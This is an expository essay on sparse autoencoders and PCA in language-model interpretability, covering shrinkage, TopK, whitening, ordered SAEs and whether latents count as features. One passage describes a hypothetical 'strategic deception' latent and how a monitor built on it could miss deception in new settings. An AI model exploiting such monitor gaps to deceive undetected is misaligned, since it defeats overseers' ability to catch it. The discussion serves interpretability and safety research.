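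The proof also shows a weakness of the criterion. Suppose that a₁ and a₂ are sometimes active together. The vector a₁ + a₂ has a length of about 1.79, and its code in the source dictionary, (1, 1), has an L1 of 2. Adding a third direction along a₁ + a₂ would reduce the L1 to about 1.79 and the L0 from 2 to 1. If the dictionary has room, sparsity therefore favors a separate direction for a common combination of sources, even though the combination contains no new source. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one direction for every data point has the lowest L1 possible.

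### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE computes its code and its reconstruction as

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Dz

where the encoder E has one row for each latent and c holds one bias per latent. In its standard form, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

averaged over the activation vectors. The second term is the L1 norm, because ReLU leaves no negative coefficients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains what each term is for. Without the first, the encoder could assign sparse codes that have nothing to do with the activation. Without the second, it could use many small coefficients on every input. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for the encoder and decoder, while Delisle and Tan trained the two separately, which lets the direction that reads a latent differ from the direction that writes it.

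Since the coefficients can't be negative, the two-source data need four latents, with decoder directions a₁, −a₁, a₂ and −a₂. An SAE therefore needs an overcomplete dictionary here, even though the data have only as many sources as dimensions. A hand-built solution sets each encoder row to 2.5 times the matching decoder direction, every encoder bias to −1.5, and b to zero. The projections of a₁ onto the four directions are 1, −1, 0.6 and −0.6. The encoder turns these into 1, −4, 0 and −3, and ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, giving the code (1, 0, 0, 0). The bias acts as a threshold that removes the 0.6 a₂'s latent picks up only because the two sources aren't perpendicular.

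The L1 penalty also makes coefficients too small, an effect called shrinkage. The penalty grows with the size of each coefficient, so the network can lower its loss by shrinking coefficients below the values that best reconstruct the data. For a data point of length one and a single latent in the right direction with coefficient z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.9 instead of 1, and the reconstruction is 10% too short. Shrinkage has motivated several variants of the architecture.

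TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by keeping only the k largest coefficients for each input and setting the others to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error. The user sets the number of active latents directly, whereas an L1 penalty requires trying different values of λ until the average number reaches the target. On the two-source data, TopK with k = 1 finds the right latent even if the encoder uses plain projections, because the projection onto the right latent is 1 and the projection onto the other is 0.6.

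But TopK does not distinguish between codes with at most k active latents. With k = 2, the dictionary u₁, −u₁, u₂, −u₂ also reconstructs the two-source data perfectly, so the principal components score as well as the sources. An L1 penalty would still be lower for the sources. The number of active latents in a language model is unknown, and researchers usually pick a round number for k.

Delisle and Tan found that TopK's lack of a penalty on coefficient size has a large practical effect. In many language models, a few tokens produce extremely large activation values, so the first principal component can hold most of the variance, about 97% in the middle layer of GPT-2. One latent pointing along this component could reconstruct it. Two latents that lean away from it at an angle θ, in opposite directions, can reconstruct it equally well because their sideways parts cancel. To reconstruct a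 component of size a, the single latent needs a coefficient of a, while the pair needs coefficients that add up to a/cos θ. At 60°, the L1 penalty is twice as large for the pair, but TopK allows either code.

TopK SAEs trained from different seeds rebuilt the first component from different sets of latents. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. Only 6.4% of the top 50 had a counterpart in another run, defined as a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with theirs. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised this share to 94.9%. The average number of active latents fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the reconstruction error hardly changed.

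This is strong evidence that L1 and TopK are not interchangeable, even at the same sparsity and error. However, the L1 penalty mostly resolved the ambiguity around one dominant component, and agreement between seeds over the whole dictionary rose only from 46% to 57%. L1 also has to be tuned. In other GPT-2 runs, with gradient clipping and other changes, the same penalty switched off nearly every latent.

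### From PCA to an SAE, one setting at a time

PCA and an SAE differ in four settings. Changing these one at a time shows the effect of each. The orthogonality constraint must be dropped before the dictionary can become overcomplete.

| Change | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Start with PCA | exact solution, ordered axes, unique if the eigenvalues differ | directions can't follow sources that aren't perpendicular |
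| Drop orthogonality | directions may lie along slanted sources | order and uniqueness; the error doesn't improve |
| Allow more directions than dimensions | room for more features than dimensions | unique codes; zero error no longer says anything about the directions |
| Put a ReLU after the encoder | different inputs can use different latents; thresholds can remove interference | negative coefficients; any guarantee that training finds the best solution |
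| Add an L1 penalty or TopK | a reason to prefer directions that give short codes | some accuracy; the result now depends on λ or k |

The second and third changes give the method more freedom but no criterion for choosing among the solutions they allow. Sparsity supplies that criterion. Even with sparsity, the method could not have found a₁ and a₂ if its directions still had to be perpendicular.

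Without its sparsity penalty, an SAE matches PCA only if it is linear and has a narrow hidden layer, and even then it matches only the subspace. A narrow ReLU autoencoder can come close, because its biases can keep all the units active on all the data, making it effectively linear. Johnson and Corcoran trained one with three units on three-dimensional Gaussian data, without a penalty. Its directions often lay near the principal axes, though they were not always at right angles to one another.

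With six units, the directions formed opposite pairs. This makes sense, because

ReLU(wᵀx) − ReLU(−wᵀx) = wᵀx

so a pair of opposite units copies one coordinate exactly. With twice as many units as dimensions, a network can copy everything this way, and any basis will do. Nothing draws it to the principal components. Johnson and Corcoran saw the same pairs in images of handwritten digits, with a dictionary 1.5 times as large as the input.

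One unit of each pair is always off, so half of every code is zero even without a sparsity constraint and even though Gaussian data have no sparse sources. Zeros in a ReLU network's code are therefore evidence of sparse structure only if there are many more of them than rectification alone would produce.

Cunningham and colleagues trained a dictionary without the sparsity penalty as a control. They ran Pythia-410M, a small language model, on sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", replaced some of the coefficients with those from a run with a different name, and measured how far the output moved towards that of the second run. Sparse dictionaries needed fewer replaced coefficients than PCA to move the output equally far. The dictionary without the penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage came from the penalty and not from the autoencoder. A stronger penalty also made the reconstruction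 worse, which limited how close the output could get to that of the second run.

### How much better sparse codes reconstruct

Delisle and Tan compared PCA and SAEs at the same number of coefficients. They excluded the first principal component because it would have dominated the results. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

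The comparison included two forms of PCA. The fixed form uses components 2 through 65 for every token. The adaptive form uses the 64 components with the largest squared coordinates for each token, which is the best possible choice when the directions are perpendicular. The SAEs were TopK SAEs with four times as many latents as dimensions and 64 latents active per token. The table shows what share of the variance outside the first component each method leaves unexplained.

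| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The step from fixed to adaptive PCA isolates the benefit of choosing directions separately for each token. In GPT-2, it removes 0.18 of the unexplained variance. The step from adaptive PCA to the SAE removes another 0.22, which must come from the dictionary itself, since adaptive PCA already makes the best use of perpendicular directions. In most of the other models, the second step is by far the larger. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having four times as many directions from the benefit of having better ones. Separating them would require SAEs of different widths, because a PCA basis can't be widened.

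The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, which had to reconstruct the first component with the same 64 latents they used for everything else, while PCA could use all 64 coefficients on the rest. When Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training and added it back afterwards, the SAE's figure fell from 0.32 to 0.21 in Qwen-2.5-7B but barely changed in GPT-2.

Counting only coefficients understates the size of an adaptive method's code, which must also record which directions it uses. Recording a choice of 64 out of GPT-2's 767 remaining components takes about 310 bits per token, and recording a choice of 64 out of the SAE's 3,072 latents takes about 440. Fixed PCA needs none of these bits. The SAE's advantage in error over adaptive PCA seems too large for the extra 130 bits to explain, but the true advantage is smaller than it appears in the table.

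The results are good evidence that activations have structure that PCA misses and a sparse dictionary can use. They don't show that the latents match features, because a direction for a common combination can also improve a sparse code, as the example of a₁ + a₂ showed. With 64 latents, the SAEs also left between 12% and 32% of this variance unexplained.

### Whitening the data first

PCA can also prepare data for an SAE. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) use PCA to whiten the activations, train the SAE on the result, and then convert the reconstruction back to the original scale. ICA and classical sparse coding routinely include whitening, but most work on SAEs has dropped it.

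Whitening can help, as it does with the two-source data. It makes the sources perpendicular, so the latent for a₂ no longer responds to a₁ and the encoder doesn't need a threshold. It also increases the reward for finding the sources, because the L1 of the principal components rises from 1.34 times that of the sources to 2/√2, or 1.41, times. According to Johnson and Corcoran, earlier work had shown that sparse autoencoders, sparse coding and ICA have loss functions from the same family only if the data are approximately white.

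Sarawatula and Klindt tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 66,000 latents. They used top-1 sparse probing, which measures how accurately a yes-or-no question about the input can be answered using only the single best latent, averaged over 35 tasks. For TopK SAEs, whitening raised this accuracy from 0.754 to 0.809 but lowered the variance explained from 0.837 to 0.794. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty changed similarly, with accuracy rising from 0.757 to 0.812 and variance explained falling from 0.813 to 0.772.

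So the SAEs that reconstructed better were worse at isolating concepts in single latents. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening makes the SAE use some of its capacity on directions with little variance, some of which may be noise. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to choose an SAE by reconstruction error and sparsity alone.

Results on other measures are less uniform. One test removes latents linked to a class and checks whether performance drops only for that class. Whitening raised the score of ReLU SAEs on this test by 372%, from 0.021 to 0.098, but that was still below the 0.141 that TopK SAEs reached without whitening. For TopK SAEs, the change was not statistically significant. Whitening may therefore partly repair a weakness of ReLU SAEs that TopK SAEs don't have to the same degree.

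Sarawatula and Klindt also simulate a two-dimensional case in which the sparsest solution misses the true directions before whitening and matches them afterwards. They restrict encoder directions to length one and measure sparsity as the inverse of the average absolute output. A direction with little variance always gives small outputs, so it scores high on this measure whether or not its outputs are sparse. This may explain some of the mismatch before whitening. Unlike an SAE's loss, the measure has no reconstruction term.

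When one component dominates, removing only that component can work better than whitening. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening lowered the error outside the first component by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value. Removing only the first component and adding it back lowered the error outside it by 38% and also lowered the total error.

### Ranking the latents

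The other hybrid, the Matryoshka SAE, adds a coarse version of PCA's ordering. The latents in an ordinary SAE have no order, so latent 7 in one training run doesn't correspond to latent 7 in the next. A Matryoshka SAE divides the dictionary into nested groups, each containing the previous one, and trains every group to reconstruct the activations by itself. The early latents then have to be useful without the later ones, which tends to make them more general. For example, an early latent might respond to punctuation and a later one to commas. The order of the latents that each group adds is still arbitrary.

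Wang and colleagues take this to its limit in their ordered SAE, where each added latent makes a new group. They use the nested dropout loss that recovers the principal components in order, except that the code keeps only its m largest entries before the loss truncates it to the first ℓ latents.

One test of the ordered SAE used artificial data with 100 directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some active much more often than others. The rank correlation between the learned order and the true order of frequency was 0.73 for the ordered SAE and 0.02 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The learned directions were also closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 against 0.48. Unexpectedly, the ordered SAE also had the lowest reconstruction error, even though its loss is more restrictive. On a second artificial dataset, its order was still better, but its directions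 were only about as consistent as the other SAEs' and its error was higher, so the gain in order looks more dependable than the gain in accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that can't be right in general. According to the theorem, if the data have a unique sparse dictionary, minimizing the ordered loss should recover it exactly, with the most frequent directions first. The two sources give a counterexample when the data consist only of the points a₁ and a₂, equally common, and there are two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The loss gives equal weight to the reconstruction from the first latent and the reconstruction from both. If the latents are the sources, both together make no error, but the first alone misses half the points completely, so its error is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.25. If the first latent is instead the principal component u₁ and the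 second is never active, both reconstructions have an error of 0.2, so the average loss is 0.2, which is lower than with the sources.

Ranking and sparsity conflict in this example because ranking rewards an early latent for explaining as much as it can by itself, which is why the first principal component fell between the sources, while sparsity rewards a latent for being specific. The outcome depends on how much weight the early latents get. Here, the sources do better than the principal component only if the first latent alone has a weight below 0.4.

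On real models, the benefits were mostly in the early latents. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma-2 2B from nine seeds. The rank correlation of matching latents between runs was nearly 0.8, higher than for Matryoshka SAEs. The early latents also pointed in more similar directions across runs than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen groups. This advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAE was less consistent. In Pythia-70M, the advantage disappeared at about 128 latents. The later latents of an ordered SAE appear in fewer of the reconstructions it trains on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they move less during training. When two runs shared a seed but used different text, the order of their latents agreed almost perfectly, probably in part because many late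 latents had stayed close to their common starting point.

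## What it would mean for a latent to count as a feature

Ordering the latents was an attempt to make training runs agree, and such agreement is one of four standards people use to judge whether a latent is real. The others are that the latent makes sense to a reader, that editing it changes the model's output, and that it helps explain how the model works. The best-known latents seem to meet all four, which makes the standards easy to confuse, but a latent can meet some and fail others.

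### Four standards

A latent is describable if someone can write a description that predicts when it is active on new inputs. It is reproducible if independent training runs find it. It is causally relevant if changing it changes the model's output as the description predicts. It is a unit of computation if it belongs to the best account of how the model gets from input to output.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, similarly distinguishes between recovering a structure, interpreting it, showing that the model uses it, and putting it to practical use. Success at one doesn't imply success at another. For example, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that common scores for descriptions of latents can be about as good for a network with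 random weights, which has learned nothing, as for a trained one.

The last standard depends on what makes an account the best one. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a useful answer by defining two kinds of features. Features of the activations are those that give the shortest description of the activations at a layer. Features of the model are those that make the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible. Each node in this graph is a feature, and an edge means that the model uses one feature to compute another.

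The two criteria can conflict. Suppose a layer represents objects in ten colours and ten shapes, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with one latent per combination, such as "blue square", needs 100 latents but has only one active per object. A dictionary of separate colours and shapes needs 20 latents and has two active. If there is room for 100, sparsity favours the combinations. But if the next layer has one detector for each colour and each shape, every combination must connect to two detectors, which makes 200 edges. Separate colours and shapes need 20. The "blue square" latent is describable and probably reproducible, and adding it to an activation makes later layers respond as they would to a blue square. It is still not one of the variables they use. (Apollo Research's own version has two colours and two shapes.)

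A direction can also be describable and reproducible without affecting the output. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them to get |x|. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the first principal component of the two activations is (1, −1)/√2, which explains 80% of the variance. The coordinate along this direction is proportional to x, so the direction is easy to describe, and PCA will find it every time. But the next layer's output depends only on the sum of the neurons, so setting this coordinate to zero does not change the output.

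An edit can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use the edited direction. Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) that patching, which copies part of an activation from one input to another, can have the intended effect through a pathway that is normally dormant. For example, let an activation have coordinates c₁, c₂ and c₃, and let the output be 2c₂ + c₃. A concept with value t, either 1 or −1, sets both c₁ and c₃ to t, while c₂ is always zero, so the output equals t. Suppose we take an input with t = −1 and replace its component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from an input with t = 1. The activation changes from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), and the output flips from −1 to 1. The flip comes entirely from the change in c₂, which never varies on ordinary inputs, because the output doesn't depend on c₁.

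Ablation can also miss something the model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that ablating it may have no effect if another pathway carries the same information.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the part of a system that does the representing, such as a pattern of firing neurons, and the content is what it represents, such as the presence of a predator. In a neural network, a curve detector is a vehicle whose content is a curve in the image. The philosopher Iwan Williams argues in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both vehicles and contents, sometimes within one paper.

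A feature, in the sense of a property that a model represents, is the content of a representation. A latent is at most a hypothesis about the vehicle, meaning the part of the model that represents that content. It could be wrong because no single direction represents the property, or because the model doesn't represent it anywhere. A label such as "Arabic script" is a separate hypothesis about the content, and either hypothesis can be wrong while the other is right.

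It is harder to say what gives a vehicle its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what would make an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that content comes from causal role: a state represents whatever the matching variable stands for in a suitable causal model of the computation. It also requires that a representation can be wrong, which would be impossible if a latent's content were simply whatever activates it.

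Bricken and colleagues studied an Arabic latent and found that 19% of the tokens that activated it were not in Arabic script. The latent may have activated on those tokens by mistake, or it may represent something slightly different from Arabic script. We can't tell which by collecting more activating tokens. We would have to find out what later parts of the model do with the latent.

### The argument for the strongest claim

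The strongest claim about SAEs is that their latents are the units in which a model computes, and that people can understand them. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Activations are sparse sums of single directions.
2. Only one such decomposition exists.
3. Its elements can't be divided further, and SAE training finds them.
4. People can describe these elements.
5. The model computes with them.

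Versions of the individual premises are common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes the strong linear representation hypothesis among the field's core hypotheses, while acknowledging that nobody has rigorously proved them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as units that cannot be disentangled into simpler, distinct factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism. The comparison supports premise 3 less than it seems to, because cells have parts and biologists treat them as basic only for some questions.

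Few researchers would defend all five premises together, but some plans for AI safety seem to need something close to them. One such plan is to list all of a model's features and check that each is safe. If any of the premises is false, the list could be incomplete or misleading, although a good deal would survive:

| If this premise fails | What can still be true |
|---|---|
| 1. Sparse sums of single directions | Latents describe part of each activation, but a missing latent is not evidence that the model lacks a property |
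| 2. Uniqueness | Several dictionaries may be equally accurate, and only what they agree on is a safe conclusion about the model |
| 3. Indivisible elements that SAEs find | Latents may be useful mixtures; if only the training fails, a better method could still find the elements |
| 4. Description | The model may compute with the elements, but a list of labels leaves part of the computation unexplained |
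| 5. Computation | Latents may still summarise activations, reveal patterns in text and allow some control over outputs |

The first four premises could all be true and the fifth false, because the first four concern the activations at a layer and people's ability to describe them, while the fifth concerns what the rest of the model does with those activations. Even a proof that the sparse decomposition is unique would therefore not settle the strongest claim.

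### Where researchers stand

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) comes closest to defending the first three premises. It postulates that a model builds each representation from at most K of M fixed directions, called atoms, and that the atoms' values can be recovered from that representation. From this it proves, under further conditions, that the atoms are unique and that larger SAEs recover more of the common ones. It calls a latent that mixes several atoms a "molecule", and an SAE with enough latents and suitable sparsity should break molecules up.

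They say that the theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist, and that a reader might even take so strong a conclusion as evidence against the postulate. They also find it remarkable that people can understand latents at all. Their explanation, that people and models both rely on sparse representations, is only a hypothesis. Their experiments used the outputs of two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. No later layer computes with this vector, so the experiments provide little evidence about premise 5.

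Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are made of such elements, but they listed criteria for a useful decomposition. People should be able to interpret when each element is active and how it affects later layers, the two interpretations should agree, and the elements together should explain a significant part of what the layer does. A dictionary could meet these criteria even if other dictionaries also met them and its elements could be divided further.

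Two of their decisions bear on premise 5. They trained the SAE on activations alone, so the latents' effects on the output could serve as a separate check. They also avoided some more powerful algorithms, partly because these might recover features that the model can't access. An SAE resembles an ordinary layer of a language model, so the model could plausibly access any feature an SAE recovers. Using an SAE is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the model does access those features.

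Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* against the idea that a large enough catalogue of understandable directions would describe a model completely. He accepts that models represent many things as directions, and that SAEs find some of them.

One of his objections is that the world may have no natural stock of simple concepts. It is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds, and whether a model should represent "dog" and "greyhound" separately. Another is that a variable can have a clear job without a meaning outside the program. For example, a program that repeats a step may keep a counter of the repetitions. If a model did this internally, the counter would be a unit of computation, but the texts that activate it would probably not reveal its purpose.

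Smith also objects to giving each latent one fixed meaning. In small Pythia models, he found latents that appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. The same latents often looked more specialised when judged by the texts that activated them most across the whole dataset. He argues that a latent's meaning is its use in the network, which may vary between contexts.

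Smith's deepest objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search found better positions after it. The program then has an explicit record of its choice but perhaps not of its reasons, which lie in the search as a whole. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, so the example shows what is possible and isn't evidence about actual models. Still, it shows why a complete list of explicit features might omit something as important as a goal. The objection has much less force if we only want to find some worrying representations.

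Others doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control, and this standard may favour different dictionaries for different purposes. If so, it isn't necessarily a problem that a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones.

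*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2025 position paper, recommends using SAEs to discover concepts that nobody specified in advance, which fits this view. Such discoveries can be valuable whether or not the model computes with the latents that suggested them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg co-wrote the paper, so one can evidently hold both a pragmatic view of what SAEs are good for and an ambitious theory of what they find.

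Premise 5 still matters, even though the pragmatic view seems right about many uses. A post titled *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …* describes a hypothetical SAE trained on a model that plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. The SAE finds a "strategic deception" latent, but the deception comes from a more general "power dynamics" feature, and the deceptive moves in these two games happen to cluster together. A monitor based on the latent would work on the games but could miss deception elsewhere. Someone who cares only about usefulness would therefore still want to know what the model computes with, at least if the monitor has to work in new situations.

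### Are the factors of intelligence real?

Psychologists had a similar dispute about test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and explained this by a general factor, later known as g. Realists take g to be something in people that causes their scores, while others take it to be only a summary of the correlations between tests.

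Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that correlations of this kind don't require a general ability. Suppose the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities of equal importance, and test i draws on a random fraction pᵢ of them. Tests i and j then share a fraction pᵢpⱼ of all the abilities, so the correlation between them is

pᵢpⱼ / √(pᵢpⱼ) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

A single factor that correlates at √pᵢ with each test i, and accounts for everything the tests share, predicts exactly the same correlations. More data on correlations therefore could not separate the two explanations. For example, if two tests draw on 64% and 25% of the abilities, their correlation is 0.4. A general factor that correlates with them at 0.8 and 0.5 also gives 0.4.

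Thomson's argument shows that a factor can fit perfectly without being a cause, so an SAE's accurate reconstruction can't establish premise 5. The argument doesn't show that g is unreal, since his small abilities were just as hypothetical.

The comparison has limits. SAEs use sparsity as well as correlations, which provides more information for choosing between explanations. More importantly, interpretability researchers have every weight of the network and can change any activation, whereas Spearman and Thomson had only the scores and could not look inside their subjects or set a factor to a chosen value. The dispute over g also concerned differences between people, which need not correspond to any process within one person, while an SAE describes a single model's activations on different inputs. Experiments can therefore address whether a latent is a cause or a summary.

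### A latent for giraffes

A thought experiment shows how much these experiments need to establish. Suppose a model with 60 layers draws animals on request. The first 30 layers reduce the request to 50 numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The remaining layers turn these numbers into a picture and have no variable for "giraffe". An SAE trained on the later layers might still find a giraffe latent and an elephant latent, because one active latent per picture is sparser than 50. A larger dictionary might add a latent for fat giraffes.

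Only the fourth standard rules out the giraffe latent as a feature. The latent is describable, and training with different seeds would probably produce it, since all giraffe requests lead to similar activations. It also passes a simple causal test, because adding its direction moves the 50 numbers towards a giraffe's values and the model draws something like a giraffe.

The failure would show up on unusual inputs. If we set the 50 numbers to suitable values by hand, the model can draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. A catalogue of familiar animals gives no reason to expect this. Suppose there are only two numbers, neck length and furriness, and that a giraffe is (0.9, 0.2) and a bear is (0.2, 0.9). A furry animal with a long neck, (0.9, 0.9), is then 0.82 times the giraffe vector plus 0.82 times the bear vector. The reconstruction is perfect, but "giraffe and bear" is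 a poor description of one long-necked, furry animal. Doubling the giraffe latent would give the later layers twice the neck length and twice the furriness, rather than the more typical giraffe we might expect if the latent meant "giraffe".

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the artificial features were both the causes of the data and the things the network had to store. In an image generator, the two differ. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes causal representation learning, a neighbouring field in which researchers assume that real factors generated the observations and try to recover them. Animal species are plausible factors behind a set of requests for animal pictures. An SAE that recovers the species captures something true about the requests, but doesn't show how the model's later layers produce the pictures.

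A good reply on behalf of SAEs is that a language model does a huge number of tasks but only a few at once, so a variable like tail length is irrelevant to most texts. Even variables that are all active together within one task are therefore sparse over the whole dataset. An SAE with a limited dictionary may also learn 50 shared latents rather than 1,000 latents for separate animals, because this leaves more of the dictionary for other tasks.

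The reply makes the giraffe problem less likely in language models, but the result depends on how the SAE trades off dictionary size against sparsity. Neither the reply nor this trade-off shows what later layers use. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues does not settle the question either, because it assumes that features occur in rich enough combinations. A dataset containing only a few kinds of animal, each with its own fixed proportions, would violate that assumption.

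### Telling real directions from made-up ones

Latents may reflect the dataset, and one way to address this is a test that doesn't use the dataset. The post with the strategic deception example proposes the challenge of distinguishing five real latents from five made-up ones with similar properties, with access to the model and an individual prompt but not the dataset. This is possible in small networks with superposition, because training visibly adjusts the weights to the feature directions.

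The post's motivating example is a language model trained without Wikipedia. An SAE trained on the model's activations on Wikipedia articles might learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax. According to the post, this latent couldn't be a feature of the model, because nothing in training would have led the model to reserve a direction for it. That seems plausible, though the model could have learned more general features of markup and citations, and the latent might be a mixture of them. Under the proposed test, such a direction should be no more special to the model than other mixtures are.

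Researchers have run such tests by pushing an activation in different directions and measuring how strongly later layers react. An early study, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024), found that latents from SAEs with fewer active latents affected the output more, so the result depended partly on a setting the researchers chose. In *Finding features in transformers*, models reacted to much smaller pushes along contrastive directions, such as the average difference between English and Mandarin prompts, than along SAE latents or random directions. This counts against treating the latents as features, or at least suggests that contrastive directions are closer to what those models use.

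*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) asks instead whether a model treats a pure direction differently from a mixture of two. For a push with components a and b along two candidate directions, the response depends in the simplest case on

|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ

If p is 2 and the directions are perpendicular, only the length of the push matters, so a mixture has as much effect as a pure direction of the same length. Mixtures have less effect when p is greater than 2. At p = 4, for example, an equal mixture of length one scores 0.5, while either pure direction scores 1. We would expect this if the network suppresses small, accidental activity along each of its features but lets real activity through.

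The controls in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* were principal components, random directions, and 40 differences between activations on unrelated prompts. These differences have the same covariance as real activations, so they are much better controls than random directions. The paper concludes that models give preferential treatment to contrastive directions and to SAE latents, or to directions close to them, but not to the controls. The result for contrastive directions held in six model families.

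This is better evidence for premise 5 than any score for descriptions, because it depends on how the model responds rather than on which texts activate a latent. The giraffe latent might well fail the test, since layers that only read furriness and neck length would not be expected to respond differently to a pure giraffe than to a mixture of giraffe and bear. However, the SAE directions in the experiment were the 33 most active latents in a sample of 10,000 web texts, and may not be representative of the thousands of others. The test also concerns only vehicles, not what they represent, so a direction could pass it with an entirely wrong label.

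## Concepts that occupy several dimensions

The first premise of the strongest claim is that activations are sparse sums of single directions. Even if separate contributions add up, each may need more than one number to describe it. This seems likely for concepts such as the day of the week or the colour of an object, whose values form a cycle or a continuous range.

### The circle of weekdays

The best-known counterexample came from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and applied PCA to the result. For one group in GPT-2, the second and third components placed the seven weekdays around a circle in calendar order. Other groups gave circles of months and of years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles of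 days and months. The first component mostly measured intensity, which sets the radius of the circle, so the full shape is more like a cone.

PCA or the SAE alone would probably have missed the circle. Weekday names are rare, so they contribute little to the total variance of the activations, and PCA on the whole dataset would be unlikely to find their plane. The SAE isolated the weekdays but spread them over several latents, none of which looks like part of a circle on its own.

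To distinguish a truly two-dimensional representation from two one-dimensional ones, Engels and colleagues call a representation reducible if shifting and rotating it can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, would never be active together. Real data rarely fit either case exactly, so they scored how close each group came. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility. The researchers found few other examples they could interpret, and could not tell whether such representations are rare or their method missed them.

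Engels and colleagues also tested whether the circles affect answers to questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They moved the activation at the weekday's token to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation.

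### Two components or many latents

Suppose a concept's value is an angle θ, its activation vector is (cos θ, sin θ), and all angles are equally common. The activations then lie on a circle, and both eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are ½. Two principal components reconstruct every point exactly, but keeping only one loses half the variance.

If n latents have evenly spaced directions and only one may be active, the nearest latent is at an angle φ of at most π/n from the point. Its best coefficient is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of 1 − cos²φ = sin²φ. This error is largest halfway between two latents, where it is sin²(π/n).

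If two latents can be active at once, four latents along the positive and negative axes reconstruct every point exactly. A larger dictionary still lowers the L1 penalty. With n evenly spaced latents, the coefficients on the two nearest add up to tan(π/n)/(π/n) on average, which falls as n grows.

| Latents (n) | Worst squared error, one active | Average squared error, one active | Average L1, two active, no error |
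|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 32 | 0.0096 | 0.0032 | 1.003 |

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version of the result in the last column. If a concept fills a sphere in two or more dimensions and a dictionary already has a perpendicular basis for it, adding any other direction in the same subspace lowers the L1 loss, assuming a moderate penalty and the best possible codes. The paper also proves that if a concept varies in d dimensions and at most k < d latents are active, the number of latents needed for a worst-case distance of ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). With one active latent, halving ε doubles this bound for a circle and multiplies it by 32 for a six-dimensional concept.

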